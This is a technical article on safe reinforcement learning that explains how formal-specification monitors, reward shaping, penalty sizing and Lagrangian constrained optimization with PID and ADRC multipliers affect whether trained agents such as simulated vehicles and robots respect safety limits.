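| Logical constraint | 2 | 1,750 | none, as the monitor defined them |
| Scaled | 2 | 3,000 | yes, on entering the 40 km/h zone |
| Potential-based | 2 | 2,250 | none, as the monitor defined them |

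Three of the four monitor-based runs converged in fewer epochs (rounds of training) than the run with the standard reward, but Qian and Mitsch trained the standard agent with a learning rate ten times as high, which may also have contributed to the difference. The agents with monitor-based rewards generally drove further below the limit than the standard agent, which earned the most points under the standard formula.

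The violations in configuration 1 are the most important result for safety. Some of the trained agents entered a slower zone too fast, even though the monitor came from a proof, had the correct limit, and penalized late braking at the moment the agent chose it. The proof guarantees that a vehicle keeps to the limit if it follows the monitor, but a penalty for disobeying does not ensure that a trained agent will follow it. Qian and Mitsch suggest a heavier penalty for unsafe behaviour, or a shield that blocks it. They report no counts of violations and describe only one road, so their results do not show how often the agents failed or how they would drive on a different sequence of limits.

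### When the specification is wrong

In configuration 2, the monitor received the current limit and the position where it ends, so it required the vehicle to meet each limit by the end of its zone instead of from the beginning. The formula was the same as in configuration 1, and only its inputs differed.

The change is large at the 500 m mark, where the limit drops from 80 to 40 km/h. With the correct reading, a vehicle at 80 km/h must start braking 66 m before the mark. With the altered reading, it has to brake only in the last 4.5 m, so it can enter the 40 km/h zone at about 78 km/h without a penalty from the monitor. It can then coast at that speed for most of the zone.

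The effect on training was clearest with the scaled reward. The agent trained with it tended to reach 80 km/h right at the end of the 80 km/h zone, and carried its speed so far into the next zone that it violated even the altered monitor. The agents trained with the other two rewards did not violate it, but they may still have exceeded the posted limits.

An agent follows the condition that the program computes, and a proof does not check whether the program's inputs match the law. The margin is computed from the same inputs, so it cannot reveal a mismatch either. Qian and Mitsch made their change deliberately to show that the monitor influences what the agent learns, but an engineer who connected the wrong sensor reading would get the same result.

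A formula in *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) contained an unintended error of this kind. In this method, a vision-language model writes STL formulas for a task from a video of it, and a program then fits the numerical limits to successful robot runs. Across four manipulation tasks, robots trained on these formulas ended 67.0 percent of episodes in the goal state, compared with 59.5 percent for hand-written rewards. One task required the robot to stand a peg upright and release it. The robot got the peg upright in 59 percent of episodes, but the peg was still standing at the end in only 5 percent. Under the fitted formula, the peg counted as upright at a tilt of up to 15.9 degrees, but it tips over at 11.8 degrees. The robot could therefore release a peg that was about to fall and still satisfy that part of the formula.

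### The minimum mixes units

Even with a correct specification, the minimum compares quantities that have no common scale. Suppose the vehicle holds 20 m/s at 60 m from the sign, and the speed limit there is 80 km/h (22.2 m/s). Its margins are 5.97 m for distance, 2.2 m/s for speed and 3 m/s² for acceleration. The monitor's overall margin is the smallest number, 2.2, so distance has no effect on it until the distance margin falls below 2.2 m. If the programmer had measured distance in kilometres, the distance margin would be 0.00597 and would determine the overall margin from the start.

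The maximum causes a similar problem. A vehicle coasting at 50 m is 4.03 m short of the required distance and 3 m/s² short of full braking. Either more distance or full braking would satisfy the monitor, so the program takes the larger of −4.03 and −3, which is −3. At 40 m the vehicle is 14.03 m short, but the margin is still −3, so the penalty for coasting stops growing just as the situation becomes unrecoverable.

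The usual remedy is to divide each quantity by its range. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives the example of a robot whose position (from 0 to 10) must exceed 5 and whose battery level (from 0 to 100) must exceed 30. Without this division, the combined margin at position 6 is 1 whether the battery is at 31 or at 100. With it, the position contributes 0.1 and a battery at 31 contributes 0.01, so the battery, which is barely above its minimum, determines the margin.

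Where no natural range exists, *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) applies the tanh function, which maps any number into the interval from −1 to 1. The learner can then hardly distinguish between large violations. For example, speeds of 12 and 20 m/s past the sign have margins of −2 and −10, which tanh turns into −0.96 and −1.00. Atasever and colleagues divide the margin by a typical value from successful runs before applying tanh. With a typical value of 5, the results are −0.38 and −0.96. However, this method requires successful runs before training starts.

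### The minimum hides progress

Suppose three requirements must all hold, and their margins are −4, −3 and −1. The combined margin is the smallest of these, −4. If the learner raises the second margin to 2 and the third to 5, the combined margin is still −4, so the learner gets no credit for the improvement. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, called this the shadowing problem and looked for a better way to combine the margins.

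They proved that any rule with all the properties they wanted must sometimes lower the total when a requirement improves. Those properties include keeping the sign correct, changing smoothly, scaling with the inputs, and raising the total when any one of several equal margins improves. Their own rule is a weighted average that favours the smallest margin. With the setting from their experiments, margins of −1 and −1 give −1. Raising the second to −0.6 gives −0.92, which rewards progress as intended. But raising it further to 0 gives −0.97, and to 1 gives −1.00, so the learner loses nearly all the credit it had gained.

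Varnai and Dimarogonas tested the rule on a simulated robot that had to visit two regions every four seconds. In successful runs, the new rule produced a satisfying solution 20 to 25 percent sooner than the minimum. But when the robot got no guidance towards the regions, 60 percent of runs with the new rule found a feasible solution, compared with 84 percent with the minimum.

Simpler averages can even have the wrong sign. For example, an average that weights each margin $z$ by $e^{-z}$ turns margins of −0.1 and 2 into about +0.13, so a violation earns a positive reward. Atasever and colleagues prevent this by averaging only the negative margins while any are negative. However, improving one requirement can then lower the reward. With the same weights, margins of −1 and −0.1 average −0.74, but if the second margin rises to +0.1, it is no longer counted and the average falls to −1.

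Other researchers use more than one number to compute the reward. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) multiplies the score for each requirement by the scores for all the more important ones, so comfort counts for little while the main target is far from met. This requires the designer to rank the requirements. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, convert the formula into a "tube", a moving region that the system must stay inside. For box-shaped tubes, the reward is the weighted sum of the distances to the nearest wall in each dimension. Progress in any dimension then raises the reward, but a good position in one can compensate for being outside the tube in another. In their cart-pole experiment, the cart briefly left the tube. They note that such excursions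 could cause collisions in safety-critical settings and leave hard guarantees to future work.

Taking the minimum over time also hides progress, as in the earlier Cartpole example, where the reward stayed low after one bad wobble. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) adds a penalty for the size of the violation at each moment. If a vehicle passes the sign for a 10 m/s limit at 15 m/s and then slows to 12, the penalty would be proportional to 5 at first and then to 2. The learner therefore still has an incentive to return to the limit, which it would not have if the reward were fixed after the first violation.

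### Large margins and timid policies

A reward for large margins can also conflict with the task. Suppose the vehicle past the sign earns one point per metre and also earns its margin of $10 - v$ at every 0.1-second step. At speed $v$, it receives $0.1v + 10 - v = 10 - 0.9v$ points per step, so the best policy is to park. Parking remains the best policy even if the margin has a weight of only 0.11.

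Rewarding the average margin can make a policy less safe. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner point out that a policy that usually satisfies the formula by a wide margin can earn more than one that always satisfies it narrowly. For example, a policy that satisfies the formula with a margin of 3 in 90 percent of runs and violates it with a value near 0 in the rest averages about 2.7, while a policy that always satisfies it with a margin of 1 averages 1.

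Qian and Mitsch's logical constraint reward avoids both problems by ignoring positive margins. They also propose two scaling functions for designers who want the vehicle to drive close to the limit. The first sets the reward to the inverse of the margin, so it is 10 at a margin of 0.1 and 100 at 0.01. The reward is then highest just before a violation, where a small disturbance is enough to cause one. With the second, the reward peaks at a chosen distance from the boundary, 1.5 in their example, so the designer has to decide how much caution is enough.

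Ignoring positive margins also has a drawback, because it gives the policy no reason to keep any distance from the boundary. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, measured the effect with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target without touching two pillars. The pillars stood in roughly the same places in every episode, but the policy received no information about their size or exact position. With a penalty only for collisions, the trained arm passed within 9.6 mm of them. Adding a penalty that starts 80 mm from the surface and grows as the arm gets closer raised the minimum clearance to 47.9 mm. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger instead produced similar clearance in only one or two of ten training runs.

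Hao then tested the policies, without further training, on pillars thicker than those in training, increasing the radius from 30 mm to as much as 55 mm. The policies with the distance penalty still reached the target without a collision in more than 88 percent of episodes at every size. The success rate of the policies without the penalty was below 10 percent at the largest size. The penalty made paths about 19 percent longer.

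This evidence comes from outside the training situations, and it favours the distance-based reward. But the policy keeps a fixed distance from where the pillars stood in training, whatever their size. It avoided the larger pillars because that distance was greater than the 25 mm by which they grew, and it would hit them if they grew by more than about 48 mm.

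## When a penalty makes the best policy safe

Training moves a policy towards the highest return it can find, so engineers can rely on a safety signal only if the policy with the highest return satisfies the safety condition. Whether it does depends on the signal's form as well as its size. One common form of graded reward never changes which policy is best, so it cannot prevent a violation that increases the return. A plain penalty can prevent such violations if it is large enough and the environment is deterministic.

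### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Their answer starts from a potential, a score $\Phi(s)$ that the designer gives to every state. For each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the learner receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

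This is potential-based shaping. The proof that it leaves the best policy unchanged is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over a run of $N$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last cancels, because it is added once and subtracted once. If the run never ends and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

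For a safety condition, this means that the learner gets its penalty back. Suppose the potential is −10 while the vehicle is breaking the speed limit and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The learner loses 9.9 points when it passes the sign too fast. It then gains 0.1 points for every further step above the limit, because 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1, and 10 points when it slows to a legal speed. Discounted to the moment of the violation, these gains total 9.9 points, whether the vehicle slows down after one step, after a hundred or never. The best policy therefore still speeds if speeding earns any extra reward from the task.

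Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than a potential-based one or a rescaling can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A penalty that deters a profitable violation changes which policy is best, so it cannot be potential-based and may distort the task. For example, in a well-known 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an intuitive extra reward led a learner on a simulated bicycle to ride in circles.

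Shaping does affect how quickly the learner finds the best policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that instead starts with the potential added to its value estimates. The potential therefore works as a first guess, which experience later corrects. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) illustrate this with the Cartpole task. If the only signal is a penalty for crashing, the learner needs many episodes to trace a crash back to the tilt that caused it. With a potential that falls as the pole tilts, it learns early on that tilting is bad.

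The ideal first guess for each state would be its value under the best policy, but a designer who knew those values would not need to train the learner, as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out. Its method uses the learner's current estimates instead.

A poorly chosen potential can impair learning for as long as training lasts. *RECREG* (2026) tested a potential computed from the automaton for a safety rule, which scores each automaton state by its distance from a designated set of states. With a Q-learning method called QL-λ, training collapsed to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. The paper's own model-free learner became slightly unstable and settled on a suboptimal policy. A different, "cycle-based" potential improved both safety and task performance for QL-λ. Ng and colleagues' theorem holds for all of these potentials, but it concerns the best policy, which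 a finite amount of training may not find.

### Episodes that end

In practice, episodes end, and the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains. Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this can change the best policy. In his example, a learner chooses between two final states. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, their values become $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the learner prefers the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.1.

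Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state a run ends, even if it ends there only because time ran out. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it. Setting the last shaping reward to zero, as he had proposed earlier, is not enough, because the potentials of the states just before the end then cause the same problem.

This matters for safety because many simulators end the episode at a violation. If the potential in that final state is −10 and the program leaves it in place, the learner never gets its 10 points back, so the loss acts as an ordinary penalty and can deter violations. Setting the potential to zero, as Grześ requires, removes this deterrent.

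Qian and Mitsch's potential-based agents stayed within their monitor's condition, but this does not show that a potential can enforce a condition. The monitor was lax, and the remaining rewards for energy use and smooth driving may already have favoured policies that satisfied it. The result also does not contradict the theorem that a state potential has no effect on the best policy, because the theorem does not directly cover their margin, which depends on the chosen action as well as the state.

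### Temporal logic as advice

In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020) built a potential from a safety formula and tested what happens in the average-reward setting when violating the formula increases reward. Over $n$ steps, the shaping rewards add up to the difference between the last potential and the first, so their average approaches zero as $n$ grows.

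Jiang and colleagues' program combines the formula's automaton with a model of the environment, as in the product construction, and finds the state-action pairs from which the learner can still guarantee avoiding a violation. These pairs get a constant potential, and all others get a lower one, for example minus the distance to the nearest safe pair. Because the potential depends on the action, the learner has to add it back to its value estimates before choosing an action. Jiang and colleagues prove that this recovers the best policy for the original reward, even if that policy violates the formula.

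In one experiment, a simulated cleaning robot earned rewards for finding dirt, and its formula required it always to stay in the kitchen. The researchers compared shaping with ordinary learning and with a shield, a component that blocked actions that would violate the formula. When all the dirt was in the kitchen, the shielded robot did well from the start, and the robot with shaping soon caught up. Both learned much faster than the robot using ordinary learning. When some dirt also appeared in the corridor, the shielded robot never found it, while the robot with shaping learned to clean there too and earned more reward.

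A second formula required the robot to always keep a person in view, because dirt tended to appear where the person was. When there was also dirt in the corridor, the best policy was to stay there and let the person go into another room. Shaping again helped the robot early in training while leaving it free to violate the formula, whereas the shield forced it to follow the person.

In a cart-pole task, the reward required the cart to stay within 2.4 units of the centre. The learner failed in most trials without shaping or a shield, and did considerably better with either one. When the researchers gave shaping and the shield a limit of 2 units instead, the shielded learner earned a lower average reward than the learner with shaping.

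These results illustrate the theorem. Jiang and colleagues treat the formula as advice that may be wrong, and describe the actions it rules out as "not recommended" rather than unsafe. Abandoning the formula when breaking it earns more reward is a strength if the formula is advice. If the formula were a speed limit, the same behaviour would be a violation. In *HPRS*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) have since built potentials from sets of formal requirements with different priorities, and the same limitation applies wherever their shaping is strictly potential-based.

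### A penalty that is large enough

An ordinary penalty is not repaid, so it can change the best policy. Designers have long used penalties as a rule of thumb, without knowing whether the resulting policy would be safe, or whether a very large penalty would spoil the task. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, settled both questions for environments without chance. They proved that there is a finite threshold $p^*$ such that, for every penalty $p > p^*$, each policy with the highest penalized return has two properties:

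- It is safe from every state in the viability kernel.
- It earns the highest task reward that any safe policy can earn.

Penalties above the threshold therefore do not make the best policy more timid.

The proof compares the best returns inside and outside the kernel. From any state inside, some policy avoids failure forever and never incurs the penalty, so the best return has a lower bound that does not depend on the penalty $p$. From any state outside, failure is certain. If it comes within $T$ steps, the penalty reduces the return by at least $\gamma^T p$, so raising $p$ can make the best return outside the kernel as low as desired. Once $p is large enough, any action that leaves the kernel is worth less than any action that stays inside, so no optimal policy leaves. An optimal policy then never incurs the penalty, so raising $p$ further does not change its return, and the problem becomes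 the original task restricted to safe policies.

The theorem assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, that the task reward has upper and lower limits, and that failure ends the run. Massiani and colleagues note that the last assumption is not essential, because a larger threshold can allow for rewards earned after a failure. The proof also needs a single upper limit $T$ on the time to failure from every state outside the kernel. The vehicle meets this requirement, because if it is within 60 m of the sign and already too fast to slow down in time, it passes the sign within four seconds even with full braking. A standard model of walking does not meet it, because the model contains states from which a fall is unavoidable but takes infinitely many steps, although real robots and people fall sooner.

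A policy that fit the theorem's description would be safe even when started from viable states that no training episode reached. But the penalty has this effect only while it is part of the reward. If an engineer removes it and keeps training the vehicle, the best policy is again the one that maximises the task reward alone.

### How the discount factor sets the size

Suppose that the task reward is between 0 and 1 at every step, and that failure comes at most 50 steps after the action that leaves the kernel. A policy that takes this action can earn at most 1 point per step, which is worth $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, and it loses at least $\gamma^{50}p$. A policy that stays inside earns at least 0. The safe action is therefore better whenever

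$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\gamma^{50}p<0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{50}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives 100/0.605, or about 165. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it gives 10/0.00515, or about 1,940. The calculation assumes the unsafe policy keeps earning reward after it fails. If the run ends at the failure instead, the policy can earn reward for only 50 steps, and a smaller penalty is enough.

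| Discount factor | Share of the penalty left after 50 steps | Sufficient penalty if rewards continue after failure | Sufficient penalty if the run ends at failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 1,940 | 1,930 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 260 | 240 |
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 165 | 65 |
| 0.999 | 95.1% | 1,051 | 51 |

With a low discount factor, a penalty for failure is discounted to almost nothing when viewed from the kernel's boundary. With a very high one, the penalty is barely discounted, but if rewards continue after a failure, the learner also has much more future reward to gain. For runs that end at failure, *Safe Value Functions* gives a formula that yields a penalty of 68 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 2,147 at 0.9. The formula counts the 50 steps from the first state outside the kernel, which is one step later. All of these penalties are sufficient, but a smaller one may work in a particular environment.

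*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes the same kind of comparison for a penalty that the learner receives at every step after a failure, forever. In the example, 0.65 points per step is enough at a discount factor of 0.99, because the discounted total equals a single penalty of 65.

The sufficient penalty also depends on the signs of the task rewards. Suppose the learner loses up to one point per step until it reaches its goal, and failure ends the run. At a discount factor of 0.99, a safe policy could then lose as much as 100 points. Because failing would stop these losses, the sufficient penalty rises from 65 back to 165.

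Massiani and colleagues give an example in which failing both avoids a cost and earns a reward. A robot on a shelf loses one point per second until it reaches the far end, but gains one point per second while falling off the edge. If the shelf takes 5 seconds to cross, a fall lasts 1 second, and rewards lose about 63 percent of their value per second of delay, the penalty must exceed 4.4 points for the best policy to be safe. If the fall lasts 3 seconds, the penalty must exceed 39. The longer a policy can delay an unavoidable failure, the larger the penalty must be, so they recommend penalizing the earliest event that makes failure certain.

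A monitor with a predictive condition, like the one that includes the braking distance, can penalize the vehicle earlier. If the monitor applies the penalty one step after the vehicle leaves the kernel rather than 50 steps after, the sufficient penalty at a discount factor of 0.9 falls from 1,940 to about 11.

A badly chosen task reward can sharply raise the penalty needed to make the best policy safe. In another of the paper's examples, a simulated satellite has to hold an orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If it earns a point only for being at rest in the right place, any penalty above zero is enough, because every policy that completes the task is safe. When the researchers instead gave a point for being near the right distance at any speed, the satellite could also earn points in states from which failure was certain. The penalty then had to reach 111, although the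 reward never exceeded 1.

### Learners that keep some randomness

Many current algorithms do not look for the policy with the highest return alone. Soft actor-critic, a widely used one, also rewards the policy for keeping its choice of actions random. The measure of randomness is entropy, which is 0 if the policy always picks the same action and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ if it picks among four actions with equal probability. The learner maximizes the return plus $\alpha$ times the discounted sum of the entropies, where the designer sets the temperature $\alpha$. If $q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, including future entropy, the best policy under this objective is

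$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{q(s,b)/\alpha}}.$$

An exponential is never zero, so every action keeps some probability, including those that leave the viability kernel. No finite penalty can therefore make this policy completely safe. However, *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani et al., 2025) proves that for any small $\delta > 0$, a penalty above some finite threshold keeps the probability of each action that leaves the kernel at or below $\delta$. A large enough penalty also brings the policy as close as desired to the best random policy that never leaves the kernel. The penalty the proof needs grows only logarithmically as $\delta$ shrinks, so making $\delta$ ten times smaller always adds the same amount.

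This $\delta$ applies to a single decision. If a policy has a 0.1 percent chance of leaving the kernel at each of 1,000 decisions, it leaves at some point in 63 percent of runs. Engineers often avoid this problem by always taking the most probable action after training. Massiani and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is fully safe if the penalty is above a finite threshold.

The penalty has to grow with the temperature. Suppose a safe action is worth 7 points more than an unsafe one. At a temperature of 1, the policy picks the unsafe action about once in 1,100 decisions, but at a temperature of 5 it does so about once in five. The researchers confirmed in a small grid world with a cliff that any fixed penalty becomes too small at a high enough temperature.

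With a sufficient penalty, however, a higher temperature tends to keep the policy farther from the cliff. Only three of the four moves are safe next to the cliff, so a policy that avoids the fourth can have an entropy of at most $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ there. It can get a larger entropy bonus in open space.

Massiani and colleagues tested whether this distance helps under disturbances absent from training. A motor had to keep a pendulum within 90 degrees of upright, with a penalty of 90 for exceeding that angle. The task reward favored leaning to 40 degrees, which the motor, with its torque limited to 2, was too weak to hold. The researchers trained 25 policies at each temperature, then switched off the policies' randomness and added random pushes to the motor's torque. The table gives the share of test episodes without a failure.

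| Temperature | No pushes | Pushes up to 1.0 | Pushes up to 1.6 | Pushes up to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 61% |

At the lowest temperature, the policies never failed under training conditions but failed in most episodes under moderate pushes. The penalty was the same at every temperature, so the higher-temperature policies were safer because they stayed farther from the boundary. Staying farther away meant holding the pendulum closer to upright, which lowered their task reward. The forbidden region was the same in training and testing, so the experiment shows that these policies resist disturbances but does not show that they can recognize a new danger.

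Results were less regular for a simulated one-legged robot that had to hop forward. Under pushes of up to half its motors' strength, the robot avoided failure in 31 percent of episodes at the lowest temperature and 92 percent at a temperature of 0.8. At high temperatures, some of the trained robots stood still, which was safe but did not complete the task. Even without pushes, the average success rate ranged from 89 to 100 percent across temperatures, so some trained policies were unsafe despite the penalty.

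### Approximate values, rare violations and chance

A theorem about the best policy helps only if training finds that policy. Neural networks estimate values approximately, and an update for one state changes the estimates for similar states. At a discount factor of 0.9, the earlier example has task returns between 0 and 10 and a penalty of 1,940. A 1 percent error in the estimated penalty is about 19 points, which is more than the largest task return. The value also drops suddenly at the kernel's boundary. If the network smooths out this drop, it underestimates the value of viable states near the boundary and overestimates the value of doomed ones. *Safe Value Functions* leaves open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when policies and values are approximated.

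The learner also has to experience a violation before the penalty can affect its estimates. If a violation is so rare that it never happens in training, as can occur in Yang and colleagues' counterexample, the learner's data are the same whether the penalty is 10 or 10 million. The theorem assumes that the learner has correct values for such cases.

Raising the penalty can make exploration worse. A vehicle that has lost 1,940 points at the sign a few times may learn to stop well before it, and then it never collects the experience it needs to learn to pass at 9 m/s. *ROSARL* (2023) states in its abstract that a penalty that is too small can leave the policy unsafe and one that is too large slows learning.

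Chance undermines the theorem itself, because there may be no useful policy that is safe with certainty. Suppose that the vehicle's brakes occasionally fail, and that it has three policies to choose from:

| Policy | Task return | Chance of a violation | Best policy when the penalty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 100 | 0.1% | below about 55,600 |
| Drive slowly | 50 | 0.01% | between about 55,600 and 500,000 |
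| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | above 500,000 |

Raising the penalty is no longer harmless here, because it changes the best policy twice and eventually keeps the vehicle parked. The designer who sets the penalty is also choosing how much risk to accept, usually without knowing the probabilities in the table. *ROSARL* looks for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy minimize the probability of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the task rewards are. Its algorithm estimates this penalty during training. In the example, the policy that minimizes that probability is to stay parked.

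A fixed penalty may not produce the level of risk a designer accepts. Massiani and colleagues give an example with one safe action, which earns nothing, and one unsafe action, which earns a point and leads to failure. The permitted level of risk allows the policy to take the unsafe action with a probability of 10 percent. The best policy always takes the unsafe action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, both actions are worth the same, so every probability of taking the unsafe action is equally good and the reward does not favor the permitted 10 percent.

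## Constrained optimization with adjustable penalties

In the failing-brakes example, a designer who accepts a violation in 0.05 percent of runs cannot tell in advance which penalty will produce that rate. It would be simpler to specify the acceptable rate and let the training program find the penalty. Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommended this approach in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, partly because a fixed penalty does not change in response to violations during training.

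The usual formal version is the constrained Markov decision process. At every step, the environment produces a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 if the vehicle is above the speed limit and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a budget $d$, and the learner looks for

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of an episode. In the brake example, with a cost of 1 per violation and a budget of 0.0005, the best solution is to drive fast in 44 percent of runs and slowly in the other 56 percent. The average return is then 72.

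### One round of training

Most algorithms turn this into ordinary reinforcement learning with the help of the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the amount the learner loses per unit of cost, so it acts on the policy as an ordinary penalty. Training adjusts the policy to raise the Lagrangian $L$ and the multiplier to lower it. Lowering $L$ means increasing the multiplier when the policy is over its cost budget and decreasing it when the policy is under budget. Researchers have applied the same method to robots and, more recently, to language models.

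Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out the training loop:

1. The program runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and records the rewards and costs.
2. It averages the total cost per episode to get an estimate $\hat J_C$.
3. It updates the multiplier to $\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat J_C-d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
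4. It changes the policy in the direction that raises $(J-\lambda J_C)/(1+\lambda)$. The division stops the policy updates from growing with the multiplier.

Suppose the budget is 25, the measured cost is 50 and the step size is 0.035. The multiplier then rises by 0.035 × 25 = 0.875, for example from 1 to 1.875. The weight of the cost in the next policy update, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, goes up from 50 to 65 percent. If a later batch has a cost of 20, the multiplier falls by 0.175.

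The multiplier falls whenever the cost is under budget, so the budget works as an allowance. As long as violations earn extra reward, the learner tends to settle near a cost of 25 rather than near zero.

The right multiplier also depends on the scale of the reward. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the multiplier must also be ten times larger to have the same effect. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost part of the policy update to the same length as the reward part. With this change, training in one simulated navigation task followed nearly the same course whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

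### Overshoot and oscillation

The multiplier reacts to costs that the program has already measured, and the policy takes time to react to the multiplier. A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose that a policy trained for a long time with multiplier $\lambda$ would settle at a cost of $50/\lambda$, so that 2 is exactly the right value for a budget of 25. Suppose also that each policy update closes only a fifth of the gap between the current cost and that level. With a step size of 0.035, training goes as follows:

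| Update | Multiplier | Cost after the policy update |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 1.88 | 45.3 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 40.1 |
| 6 | 3.78 | 24.7 |
| 12 | 2.86 | 17.9 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 20.8 |
| 20 | 1.66 | 25.9 |
| 23 | 1.82 | 27.1 |

The multiplier passes the right value at the second update, but the cost is still 40, so the multiplier keeps rising until it is nearly twice as large as it should be. The policy then becomes more cautious than the budget requires, which pushes the multiplier below 2, and at update 20 the cost is over budget again.

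The update rule is a form of integral control, which adds up past errors and so responds late. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of their test environments. A larger step size shortened the swings, but in one task a very large one made the multiplier jump between extremes, and the return fell. Convergence proofs for these methods assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, but with a very small step size, training can pass through many policies that exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect.

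Their remedy is the PID controller, a standard tool in engineering whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The multiplier becomes

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess over the budget, $I$ is the running sum of past excesses (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the $K$ constants. With $K_P=K_D=0$, the rule is the plain update. The proportional term reacts at once and disappears as soon as the excess does. In the calculation above, adding it with $K_P = 0.05$ raises the first multiplier from 1.88 to 3.13 and shrinks the later excess from 2.1 to about 0.5. The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is climbing, even if the cost is still under budget.

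Stooke and colleagues tested the proportional term in four tasks with simulated robots, averaging four runs per setting. The term reduced the total excess cost over training for all but the largest integral constants. In another comparison, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

PID control needs tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, replaced it with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). Their program continuously estimates how far noise and changes in the policy are pushing the cost off course, and corrects the multiplier accordingly. It also tightens the budget gradually. If the cost starts at 50 and is not changing, the working budget at time $t$ is

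$$r(t)=25+25\,(1+kt)\,e^{-kt},$$

where $k$ sets the speed. With $k = 0.1$, it is about 43 at time 10, 30 at time 30 and 26 at time 50. A working budget that starts high tolerates violations at first, but it avoids the large early corrections that cause overshoot.

The table gives the share of training in which the cost exceeded the budget, for two tasks and two policy gradient algorithms, PPO and TRPO.

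| Task and algorithm | Plain update (%) | PID (%) | ADRC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| CarPush, TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64 | 49 | 34 |

With two other algorithms, DDPG and TD3, the gain in RacecarGoal was only a few percentage points, and the cost still exceeded the budget for about 70 percent of training. Much of ADRC's advantage seems to come from the gradual budget. When Zhang and colleagues removed it in one experiment, the violation rate rose from 33 to 65 percent, compared with 79 percent for PID.

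Violations during training matter most when the training uses a real vehicle. But oscillation also affects the finished policy, because how much it violates the constraint depends on where in the cycle training stops. On a simulated swimming robot, policies trained with PPO and PID had a violation rate of 28 percent at the end of training, compared with 14 percent for those trained with PPO and ADRC.

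### What an expected budget permits

A budget on the expected cost applies to the average over runs. If a policy has a cost of 0 in 19 runs out of 20 and 500 in the twentieth, its average cost is 25, so it meets a budget of 25. A monitor that reads a single run therefore cannot determine whether the policy meets the budget, so an expected-cost budget is not a safety condition in Alpern and Schneider's sense unless the budget is zero. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero means that violations have probability zero.

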